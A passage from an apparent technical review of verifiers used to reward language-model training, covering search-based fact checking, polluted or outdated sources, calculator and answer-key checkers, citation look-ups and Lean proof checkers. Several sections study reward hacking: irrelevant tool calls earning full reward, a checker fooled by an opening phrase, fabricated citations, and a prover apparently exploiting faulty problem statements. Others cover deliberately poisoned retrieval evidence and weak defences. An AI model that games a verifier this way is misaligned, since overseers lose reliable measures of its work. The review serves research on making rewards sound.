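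A few mistakes in the "insufficient" verdicts can change the apparent number of falsehoods. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects covered by Wikipedia, the judge marked 68.4 per cent of claims as supported, 30.5 per cent as insufficiently covered and 1.2 per cent as refuted. If one in 33 of the insufficient verdicts should have been a refutation, the refuted share would rise from 1.2 to about 2.1 per cent. The reviewer disagreed with two in 33, but the published totals don't show how many of those were refutations.

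If a verifier confuses evidence that contradicts a claim with evidence that doesn't address it, the training reward doesn't change under VeriScore, which treats the two alike. Under Binary RAR, the same mistake can change the reward from full to zero or from zero to full.

### Making the verifier quote its source

Requiring a model to cite the passage behind each decision can help keep its reading close to the evidence. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every error the model reported, false reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

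*RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do this when marking the parts of a text that a given source does not support. Existing models trained for this task gave explanations without a quotation about 20 percentage points more often when they had failed completely than when they had found at least part of an error. This is only a correlation, and harder cases could cause both the failure and the missing quotation.

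RLSeek must quote the source at every checking step, and its reward is

r = F1 − penalty.

F1 measures how well the marked passages match those marked by human annotators. The penalty is 0.5 if any step lacks a quotation. Otherwise, the program finds the longest unbroken stretch of each quotation that also appears in the source, and the penalty is the average share of each quotation outside that stretch. For example, if a 40-character quotation matches the source for 30 characters in a row, its unmatched share is 0.25, which goes into the average.

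With a 7-billion-parameter model, RLSeek reached an average F1 of 57.5 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of annotated model outputs. Ordinary GRPO training reached 54.4, and asking for quotations without the penalty reached 54.9. Without the penalty, only about 55 per cent of the quoted text matched the source, so the model often invented or reworded its evidence. Prompting alone did little for some strong models. For example, asking GPT-5 to quote raised its F1 from 42.2 to 43.2.

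The penalty checks only whether the model copied the words accurately, not whether they are relevant to the claim. Huang and colleagues report that the quotations stayed relevant during training, probably because irrelevant ones did not help the model find errors. That safeguard depends on the human annotations used to compute F1. No quotation can show that a source doesn't address a claim, so the model still has to judge that itself. The experiments also don't show whether a verifier trained this way could find the source text by searching, because Huang and colleagues supplied it.

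## Studies of errors, outdated facts and machine-written text in the sources

A verifier that searches well and reads accurately can still accept an error if its source is wrong. Some sources were wrong from the start, and others have gone out of date. Some were written by language models, which may make the same errors as the generator. Each fault can cause false acceptances or false rejections, depending on the generator's claim.

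| Fault in the source | A wrong claim passes when | A right claim fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | The generator repeats the record's error | The generator gives the true fact |
| Out of date | The generator gives the old fact | The generator gives the current fact |
| Written by a model | The text contains the generator's error | The text contradicts the generator's true claim |

False acceptance is the more likely result when the generator learned from the same page or a copy of it. Verifiers that search the same index share all these faults, so adding a second judge model gives little protection. Verifiers with separate indexes can still share a wrong record if one source copied the other, but they share an outdated record only if both indexes are out of date.

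### Errors in a machine-written encyclopedia

Measuring the error rate of a reference work is hard because the checker has to know the truth about every claim in it. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked articles about himself. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. One article merged Adair's life with that of a baseball manager of the same name. In a second article, of 5,600 words, he counted 32 errors, or about one every 175 words. Only seven seemed to be pure inventions. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, which would have had four at Grokipedia's rate.

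Both Grokipedia articles contained errors despite being marked "fact-checked by Grok", so the label doesn't guarantee accuracy. One man's entries can't establish an error rate for the whole encyclopedia.

Grokipedia can also pass on errors that people made. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an early entry claiming that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this is false and traces it to a person she considers unreliable. Removing Grokipedia from a search index would leave the original source of the claim in place.

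AI assistants already cite Grokipedia. *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times*, an article in the Indian Express, describes a Guardian test in which GPT-5.2 cited the site nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. Most of the problems occurred on obscure topics. In one answer, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia and repeated debunked claims about a historian's work as an expert witness. Anthropic's Claude also cited the site, on subjects including Scottish ales. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and shows users which ones it used.

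In a larger count by the search-analytics company Ahrefs, Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2 per cent, according to the marketing news site Storyboard18. English Wikipedia received about 2.9 million citations in the same sample. Both the test and the count concern assistants answering questions, but a verifier that uses the same search tool could open the same pages, and on an obscure subject it may find few others.

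Finding the same claim in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia adds little confidence that it is true. Adair recounts that Musk's team had Grok copy hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles and then extend them. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias' citations and found that 57 of the 100 most cited websites were the same in both. Grokipedia's articles cite twice as many sources, but a higher share of them are unreliable.

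### Five months without an edit

Grokipedia also had outdated records. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that its editing system had halted. According to a summary by PPC Land, another marketing news site, no article text had changed after 24 April, and 13,002 suggested corrections were awaiting a decision. Before the halt, the system had resolved most suggestions within minutes, ThePrint reports. By August, the encyclopedia had about six million articles. Adair writes that updates resumed in late September, after a five-month halt.

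The halt shows how long a large reference site can go unchanged with few people noticing, but not how many of its entries became wrong. Most facts about a chemist born in 1871 won't change in five months. Facts about who holds an office, what a company sells or how many people live in a town are more likely to change.

Training against an outdated record can teach the generator an old fact. Suppose a museum appoints a new director in June, but the verifier checks answers against an entry last updated in April. Of the generator's eight answers, six name the old director and pass, while two name the new one and fail. Under GRPO, each outdated answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each correct one about −1.73, so training makes the generator less likely to name the new director.

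The same can happen even when the original website is not at fault. Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, uses web pages saved before training, so its verifier doesn't have access to later corrections. Any resulting error will last for the whole training run.

### Retrieval collapse

A search index can fill with machine-written text without any visible drop in answer quality. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the search company Naver, call this retrieval collapse in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with reference answers, and saved ten Google results for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 new pages per question by combining material from the saved results, in the style of websites that publish articles to attract search traffic.

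Yu and colleagues added the new pages one at a time, until they made up two-thirds of the pool. At each stage, one of two rankers chose the top ten pages. One ranker, BM25, ranks pages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano, which also wrote an answer from the chosen pages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answer with the reference.

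| Machine-written share of pool | Share of BM25's top ten | Accuracy with BM25 | Share of GPT-5-nano's top ten | Accuracy with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

BM25 filled 81 per cent of the top ten with machine-written pages, compared with the 67 per cent expected from choosing at random from the final pool. Each machine-written page was therefore about twice as likely as an original to make the list. Some of this advantage arose because Yu and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write the pages to rank well. Greater accuracy may also have contributed, since GPT-5-mini judged 67 per cent of the machine-written pages correct and only 52 per cent of the originals.

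In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added deliberately misleading pages instead. With BM25 as the ranker, these pages made up 14 per cent of the top ten when they were a third of the pool, 24 per cent when they were half and 19 per cent when they were two-thirds. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, their share stayed below 0.1 per cent throughout. Even with BM25, the answers almost never cited a misleading page.

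When GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, almost no misleading ones got through. It may have recognised them as false, but they may also have been less relevant, because unlike the others, they had been written by GPT-5-nano without using the originals. When BM25 did the ranking, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the pollution. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy also moved between 66.6 and 69.0 per cent from one stage to another under GPT-5-nano's ranking.

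### How stable accuracy can hide a loss of independence

Suppose a verifier reads three independent pages, each right 80 per cent of the time, and follows the majority. If wrong pages all make the same error, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. In 92 per cent of those cases, one page gives the right answer, so the verifier could notice the disagreement and search further.

Now suppose the three pages are rewrites of a single page that is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so accuracy looks much the same. But whenever the answer is wrong, all three pages agree on it, so comparing them does not reveal the error, even if a second verifier reads the same pages.

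Something similar may have happened in the Naver experiment, where the new pages were more accurate on average but were derived from the old ones. Yu and colleagues infer a loss of diversity from the share of machine-written pages. They did not count how many original pages each set of top ten results drew on, and a page that combines several originals could preserve some of their variety.

### Whether search systems prefer machine-written text

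BM25 matches words, but many newer search systems use neural retrievers, which turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how closely their numbers match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers and noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO.

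Xion and Nejdl tested versions of the retrievers that had not been trained on MS MARCO. Contriever had to find passages that supported or refuted scientific claims, in a pool containing a human-written and a machine-rewritten version of each passage. Without the training, it scored 27.7 for ranking the right human-written passage first and 22.7 for the rewritten one. With the training, it scored 24.0 and 31.0. Other retrievers without the training favoured human text on one dataset and machine text on another.

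Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested 13 retrievers, five of which were trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query. These five favoured model-written text on all 14 datasets, although nine of these 70 results were not statistically significant. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences.

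Researchers still dispute why retrievers prefer model-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word is easy to predict. Model-written text usually has low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance barely better than chance. Huang, Bi and colleagues found a very weak link in the expected direction, with correlations between perplexity and ranking score of −0.021 to −0.033. They think predictability is one of several surface features that passages marked as relevant share with model-written text, and that retrievers learn these features as a shortcut. Balancing the features in the training data reduced the preference, as did removing the corresponding component from the retriever's numerical representations of text.

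In these tests, the two versions of a passage had the same meaning, so preferring one did not make the evidence less accurate. The preference could do harm when a fluent machine-written page contains an error and a clumsily written museum page has the right answer. Someone designing a verifier would also need to know how the search engine was trained, which companies that run commercial engines seldom disclose.

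### Deliberately contaminated evidence

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) measured the damage from misleading evidence on two fact-checking benchmarks. A retriever collected sentences about each claim, and a small classifier learned to assign the claim a truth label. Misleading sentences made up 3.1 per cent of the evidence collection on one benchmark and 7.4 per cent on the other, but as much as 35.2 per cent of the sentences retrieved.

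The classifier's F1 score fell by as much as 46.9 per cent, from 0.280 to 0.148, on the benchmark with six truth labels, where the classifier was already weak. On the benchmark with three labels, the largest loss was 15.2 per cent. Both figures come from single training runs. When Qazi and colleagues averaged five runs in a related test, the losses were 48 to 50 per cent with six labels and about 7 per cent with three.

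Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the training evidence and tested the classifier with clean evidence, so these figures don't show what happens when a sound verifier searches a polluted web. Training on misleading sentences led the classifier to make mistakes even with good sources. The result is most relevant to developers who train a verifier on retrieved text.

Existing defences did poorly. RAGDefender, which had detected 94 per cent of contaminated passages in its inventors' tests, caught only 27 to 38 per cent here. On one of the four combinations of benchmark and retriever, the classifier did worse with RAGDefender than with no defence. The new defence, GLAD, caught 70 to 86 per cent and recovered 73 to 80 per cent of the loss on the six-label benchmark. Using it on clean evidence did no measurable harm. However, all the misleading text came from one model, and nobody had adapted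 that text to get past GLAD.

GLAD scores each retrieved sentence by how well it fits with the others in meaning and vocabulary, and drops those that fit worst. This works if most of the evidence is sound. In the Verstraeck example, the one museum page that gives Bruges would differ from the family-history pages, and the filter might remove it.

Checking each page before it enters an index would avoid this problem, but it would be expensive. For *VEX-Bench* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues collected 5,880 misleading articles from seven language models and had an agent with web search check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the cheapest model to write with. A million articles from Grok 4.1 Fast would cost about $1,300 to write and $216,000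 to check. The checking costs are estimates based on the agent's activity, and searches account for about two-thirds of them.

Some of the articles would also score well under a reward that checks each claim separately. The agent found support for 82.7 per cent of the claims in one group of factual news stories that the models had rewritten to mislead. Articles that the models wrote from scratch often named real institutions alongside invented experts. A search could confirm that the institution exists without showing that it made the statement. Checking some claims would have required unpublished data or an expert's opinion, which the agent could not obtain.

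### What contamination does to the coverage example

In the earlier example of a verifier with a search engine, the search returned decisive evidence for 70 per cent of wrong claims, and the false acceptance rate was 0.245. Suppose that for a tenth of these covered claims, the search now returns text that repeats the error, and the verifier always believes it. The rate becomes

0.07 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.07 + 0.0315 + 0.21 ≈ 0.31.

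The share of accepted claims that are wrong rises from 15 to 19 per cent, and training increases it further. Like the shared misconception in the earlier example, the confirmed errors pass more often than true claims do, so each round makes them more common relative to true claims. They start at 2.8 per cent of all claims, compared with 60 per cent for true ones, and under the same multiplication rule they become as common as true claims after about 29 rounds. A real training run might stop well before that, and a generator can't easily learn which errors the web supports unless the same subjects keep coming up.

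### Snapshots, filters and independent sources

A dated snapshot is a copy of a corpus saved on a known day. It excludes everything written later, so a snapshot from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would contain far less machine-written text than today's web. It also leaves the verifier without information about later events. Developers could limit the training questions to facts that were settled by the snapshot's date, or write the date into each question, but neither step would correct a record that was wrong from the start.

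Provenance filters select pages by where they came from. They can easily block a single site such as Grokipedia, but not text that other sites have copied from it. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging very fluent text with few attributions before it enters an index, though they did not test this. Qazi and colleagues argue that fluency is a poor signal, because good model-written text has the vocabulary and style of legitimate evidence. Removing all machine-written text could also reduce coverage. In the Naver experiment, it would have removed the pages that were more often correct.

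A second source helps in proportion to how independent it is of the first. Suppose the verifier checks the covered claims against two sources, each source repeats the error 10 per cent of the time, and the verifier is sure to accept the error only when both sources repeat it. If the sources are independent, both repeat it for 1 per cent of covered claims, and the false acceptance rate falls from 0.31 to 0.25. If half of the second source's entries are copied from the first, both repeat it for 5.5 per cent, and the rate falls only to 0.28.

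This protection also leads the verifier to reject some correct answers. If two independent sources each wrongly contradict 10 per cent of true claims, a verifier that rejects any contradicted claim will reject 19 per cent of the true ones. It therefore needs a way to decide which source to trust, such as checking how each one obtained the fact. For Verstraeck's birthplace, a civil birth register would be a better second source than another biography, because the clerk who filled it in could not have copied a later web page.

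## Tests of calculators, answer matchers and reference databases

A calculator avoids the faults that affect web sources, but a language model still has to decide what to calculate.

### Right arithmetic, wrong set-up

Suppose the generator writes that Odile Verstraeck's factory made 40 tonnes of dye in 1900 and 50 tonnes in 1901, "an increase of 20 per cent". Both tonnages are right, but the increase is 25 per cent. The generator divided the extra 10 tonnes by the 1901 figure instead of the 1900 figure. To check the claim, the verifier has to choose the quantities, units and operation itself.

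| Verifier's call | Mistake in the call | Result | Verdict on "20 per cent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50 − 40) ÷ 40 | None | 25% | Contradicted |
| (50 − 40) ÷ 50 | Divides by the later year's output | 20% | Supported |
| (48 − 40) ÷ 40 | Uses the output for 1902, 48 tonnes | 20% | Supported |
| (50,000 − 40) ÷ 40 | Mixes kilograms with tonnes | 124,900% | Contradicted |

The calculator evaluates every expression correctly. In the second row, the verifier repeats the generator's mistake, so the calculation appears to confirm their shared error. The last call leads to the right verdict by accident, and would also lead the verifier to reject the true figure of 25 per cent. Hiding the generator's working would stop the verifier from copying the expression. But when Jin and colleagues had models solve problems again from scratch, the models usually repeated their earlier error or gave a compatible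 one.

Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, recorded where such mistakes arise when small models solve problems with a calculator. After training, Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 86.0 per cent of GSM8K's word problems right. It failed 4.8 per cent by misunderstanding the problem or planning badly, 4.3 per cent by writing a bad call or mishandling the result, and 4.9 per cent after the calculator had returned a correct result. These categories are rough, since 5.4 per cent of problems were placed in the last one before training, when the model scored zero for calculator use. The models were answering questions rather than checking claims, but a verifier with a calculator goes through the same steps.

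### Rewards for calling the tool

Dixit and colleagues also rewarded the calculator calls themselves. If the reference solution to a problem uses the calculator, the tool reward is

R = 0.2 × call + 0.2 × result + 0.6 × match.

Here "call" is 1 if the model makes at least one calculator call, "result" is the share of its calls with a recorded result, and "match" is the share whose recorded result equals the calculator's output for that expression. The calculator supplies the recorded result, so almost any valid expression will match. The formula doesn't measure whether a call is relevant, so a model that calculates 2 + 2 during a problem about trains earns the full tool reward, 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.

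The total reward weights a correct final answer at 2, the tool reward at 1, an orderly process at 0.5 and similarity with the reference solution at up to 0.25, then subtracts a penalty for length. The similarity term can slightly favour a relevant call. The scores below leave out that term and the length penalty, and assume full marks for process.

| Final answer | Useful call | Irrelevant call | No call |
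|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The outcome reward ensures that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but it does not make the useful call worth more than the irrelevant one. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the outcome reward makes no difference when all eight answers are wrong. If two of them contain an irrelevant call, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training would therefore reinforce irrelevant calls on the problems that are hardest for the model.

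Dixit and colleagues don't report a test for this kind of padding, but their other results suggest that it was not widespread. The share of appropriate calls rose from 0.71 to 0.83 during reinforcement learning, and removing the tool reward lowered accuracy from 86.0 to 81.7 per cent. GSM8K suits such a reward because nearly all its problems involve arithmetic. The risk may be greater on other tasks, and OpenAI has reported a model that used its web browser as a calculator. Researchers could detect empty calls by changing the tool's output and checking whether the final answer changes, as Li and colleagues did with Themis.

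### Recognising the same answer

Many numerical rewards come from a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, with no calculation needed. The key comes from outside both models, so a false belief they share matters much less, but the program has to recognise when two different strings express the same answer. In one problem, each of seven islands holds treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four do. The key gives 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but a rule-based checker rejected it.

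*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two checkers on 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so about half of its verdicts were wrong. For the language model, J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is at most 0.04, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers among the 500. Under Rad and colleagues' model of training, a generator would learn almost nothing from such a checker.

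Gupta and Joshi found the same contrast across the literature: rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers, while language models tend to accept wrong ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several rule-based checkers and found that they struggle with context, including answers given in different units. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these checkers recognised 86 to 93 per cent of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 per cent in general science.

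*TinyV* (2025) used two language models to review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counted a rejection as false if both models judged the answer correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejections were false by this measure, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The true figure may be lower, since language models tend to accept too many answers and two of them can make the same mistake.

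In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false rejections without human or machine judges. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical value, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites they are supposed to handle. Two of the four were configurations of the same software library, which accepted 53.8 and 79.9 per cent and disagreed on half of the answers. Spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93 per cent of the false rejections by the library's default configuration.

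These rates don't predict how often a checker will fail in training, because models write some variants more often than others. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3 per cent and the top two checkers change places.

One of the four checkers also predictably accepted some wrong answers, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000 and so treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. When Xin changed right answers by one, this checker rejected all the altered answers below 10,000 and accepted all those of 10,000 or more. A tolerance that suits a measured length is wrong for a count of people or a serial number.

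False rejections and false acceptances have very different effects on training. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting natural false rejections by a rule-based checker raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. False acceptances by a language-model checker can do much more damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted a mere opening phrase, and 94 per cent of the generator's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A rule-based checker that needs a number to compare would reject both the opening phrase and the empty answers.

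### Eight answers, one kind of mistake

Eight answers to the same question often take the same form, so a checker that can't read one of them may fail on all eight. If its mistakes were independent, some would average out across the eight answers. Xin tested whether they are independent in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

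The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.50 to 0.56. When k measurements have the same correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The effective number of independent answers is therefore

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 8 / 4.71 = 1.7.

The correlation varies greatly with the form of the answer.

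| Form of answer | Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Units written as text | 2,444 | 0.00 |
| Trailing spaces | 1,723 | 0.09 |
| Small numbers | 8,648 | 0.38 |
| Fractions | 3,826 | 0.47 |
| Other symbolic expressions | 7,550 | 0.59 |
| Large numbers | 243 | 0.66 |
| Intervals and ordered pairs | 147 | 0.66 |
| Square roots | 270 | 0.69 |

Spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures in Xin's earlier audit. Here, errors involving trailing spaces hardly cluster, because one answer in a group may end with a stray space while the others don't. A square root, by contrast, is usually part of the solution, so it appears in most of the right answers.

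Answer forms may not explain all of the 0.53 correlation. Some questions are harder to check than others, and pooling easy and hard questions produces a correlation even if errors on each question are independent. Xin did not separate the two effects. She also calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts, without human labels, so it may partly reflect groups in which the model got every answer right or every answer wrong.

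The effect on training depends on whether the whole group fails. If the checker rejects all eight right answers in a group, every advantage is zero and the question is wasted. If it rejects only the two written as decimals, the generator learns to write fractions, which does little harm. A second rule-based checker would seldom change which answers training favours. When Xin compared four configurations, at most 0.83 per cent of groups contained an answer that one configuration would have encouraged and another discouraged. A second checker with the same gaps would also reject all eight answers, so that question would still be wasted.

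### Checking that a cited work exists

References need checking, and they seem well suited to automatic checking because a paper either appears in a bibliographic database or doesn't. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 open-weight models. Asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent in models that had undergone post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

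Naboulsi's pipeline first looks up each citation in databases of papers and court decisions. If the look-up doesn't confirm that the work exists, a language model with web search checks again. On 50 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the pipeline was right 96 per cent of the time, while the database look-ups alone were right 46 per cent of the time. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 88 per cent. That is only four citations fewer than the pipeline got right, and the difference could be chance.

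A second test used 150 citations and deliberately included many fabrications, of which the pipeline caught 78 per cent. After weighting for how Naboulsi drew the sample, the pipeline scored 0.719, compared with 0.546 for accepting every citation. Naboulsi warns against treating the fall from 0.96 to 0.719 as a decline, because the samples came from different models and the second test had stricter labelling rules. The second test is more informative about shared errors because it contains enough fabrications to show whether the pipeline can catch them.

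Database confirmations were the weakest part of the pipeline. It had accepted them without further checks, but only 12 of the 20 sampled were right. When Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 confirmations, the estimated fabrication rate for post-trained models asked for citations rose from 57 per cent to the 74 per cent reported above. The language model's verdicts that a citation was real after all were much more reliable, with 43 of 45 correct. Naboulsi alone labelled all the samples.

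The language model's verdicts also shifted during the study. It called 37 per cent of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, then 49 per cent of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had barely changed. It ran fewer checks in the second period, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern when the amount of checking recovered, and the cause remains unknown. A verifier that drifts like this during training could pass a citation one week and fail it the next. If the drift affected all scores equally, GRPO would cancel some of it, because it compares answers scored at about the same time.

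### Training against bibliographic look-ups

In a Stanford student project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used such a look-up as a training reward. The generator, Llama-3.1-8B, answered medical questions from memory and listed references. A program searched for each one in Crossref and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works. The reward was

R = (real − 2 × fabricated) / total − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

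or −1 if the answer cited nothing. On 40 test questions, training lowered the share of fabricated references from 85.5 to 76.7 per cent and raised the number of verified ones from 168 to 287.

The mean reward rose from −1.56 to −1.31, which is still below the −1 given to an answer with no references. If v is the share of references that are real, the main term of the reward equals 3v − 2, which exceeds −1 only when v is above one third. The trained model reached 23 per cent, and even an untrained Llama with 70 billion parameters reached only 31.5 per cent. Goyal set the score of −1 to stop models from avoiding penalties by leaving out references, but at these error rates they score higher by leaving them out. The trained model still cited about as many works as before training, perhaps because it produced too few answers without references for GRPO to reinforce them.

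Goyal describes the look-up as impossible to fool by style and reports no false acceptances on a test set of 47 references. That set contained at most 12 fabrications, since the program accepted the other 35. A checker that passed 20 per cent of fabrications would still get a clean score on 12 about 7 per cent of the time. The matching formula also leaves room for error:

score = (2 × title + author) / 3 + year bonus + 0.3 × journal.

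Title, author and journal similarity together contribute up to 100 points, and an exact year adds 40. A reference passes if it scores at least 70 and its title similarity is also above 70. A reference with a real title, entirely wrong authors and the right year therefore passes with 66.7 + 40 = 106.7 points. Under Naboulsi's rules, a real title attached to another work's authors counts as a fabrication.

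A reference that includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, fails if the DOI leads to a paper with a different title. During training, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54 to 14 per cent. Goyal interprets the drop as the model learning not to invent identifiers, which is plausible because many of the earlier DOIs were wrong. But references without a DOI are checked by a more lenient title search, so some of the measured improvement could come from easier checking. Goyal's audit didn't test this possibility, though it found no recycled or duplicated references.

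### Why existence does not establish support

One test question asked how cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis, affects liver enzymes. Before training, Goyal's model cited a study on that subject. After training, it cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Citing famous papers earned a higher reward because the model could recall their details accurately, and the formula did not penalise irrelevant papers.

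The same gap lets false claims through. Suppose the generator writes that Verstraeck was born in Ghent and cites the museum catalogue, which gives Bruges. A database can confirm only that the catalogue exists. To catch the error, the verifier would have to obtain the text, find the passage about her birth and compare it with the claim, so it would face the same access and reading problems as any search-based verifier. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the language model never assigned that label, so his rates cover only whether the works exist. Audits of deployed systems separately measure whether cited works support the claims.

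## What proof checkers guarantee and where they have failed

A proof checker tests each inference used to support a claim, which a bibliographic look-up does not do. Errors can still come from the statement it is given or from the software that runs it and reports its result.

### How a small kernel checks a proof

Lean, the proof checker used in most of this work, is a programming language in which a person or a model can state a theorem and write a proof. Much of a proof consists of tactics, commands that search for steps or fill in routine ones. Tactics are complicated and have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them being right. A tactic has to produce a proof object that spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that object.

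A proof that 3 × 4 is even can use the lemma "if b is even, then a × b is even". With a = 3 and b = 4, the kernel requires a proof that 4 is even, such as 4 = 2 + 2. If the model supplies a proof that 6 is even instead, the kernel rejects the step. The kernel also checks that the conclusion matches the stated theorem. A bug in a tactic should therefore lead at worst to a rejected proof.

When a proof passes the checker, the formal statement it proves follows from the system's axioms, which are its basic assumptions. An error shared by the generator and the verifier can't make an invalid inference pass. But claims about the world need further premises, which the checker takes as given, so a wrong birth year can lead to a false conclusion in a proof that passes, just as it can lead to a wrong answer from a calculator.

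### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the generator claims that there are infinitely many primes. A formal version is that for every whole number n ≥ 0, there is a prime p greater than n.

| Formal statement | Mistake | Proof that passes |
|---|---|---|
| For every n, there is a prime p > n | None | Euclid's argument |
| For every n, there is a number p > n | Drops "prime" | Take p = n + 1 |
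| For every n below 0, there is a prime p > n | Adds a condition that no n meets | There is no such n |

The kernel correctly accepts all three proofs because each one proves its own statement, but only the first establishes the generator's claim. With the third mistake, a model could just as easily prove that there is no such prime, since anything follows from an impossible condition.

Impossible conditions can come from notation. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/4 can become 0. A problem that assumes 16^(1/4) = 2 then assumes 16^0 = 2, which means 1 = 2, and any conclusion follows from that contradiction.

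On Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's forum, Thomas Zhu described a wrongly formalised problem in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. Two teams that build theorem provers had missed the mistake. One team's model, Kimina-Prover, didn't solve the problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "proved" it by deriving a contradiction from the faulty statement. Jason Rute replied that miniF2F has many errors, some in the original and others probably from its translation into the current version of Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had used a corrected version of miniF2F and made three more corrections.

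One bad problem changes a score on the 244 test problems by only 0.4 points. A bad problem in the training set could do more harm, and Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned to recognise and exploit such errors. The model's training method makes this plausible. Ren and colleagues used GRPO with 32 attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified. If one attempt exploits a flaw and the other 31 fail, the exploit gets an advantage of about +5.6. If half of the attempts succeed without exploiting a flaw, each success gets only +1. A flaw therefore has its strongest effect on problems that the model can rarely solve otherwise. But we can't tell from a finished proof whether the model had learned the trick or found it by chance.

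### A fault in the software around the kernel

DeepSeek's results on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition, raised a different concern. The full 671-billion-parameter model solved 49. When it wrote proofs without reasoning at length first, a 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 problems that the full model had not. Ren and colleagues attributed this to a skill for handling the sizes of finite sets, which they said the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

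The small model solved 23 of the Putnam problems without long reasoning but only 11 with it, even though long reasoning improved its results on the report's four other benchmarks.

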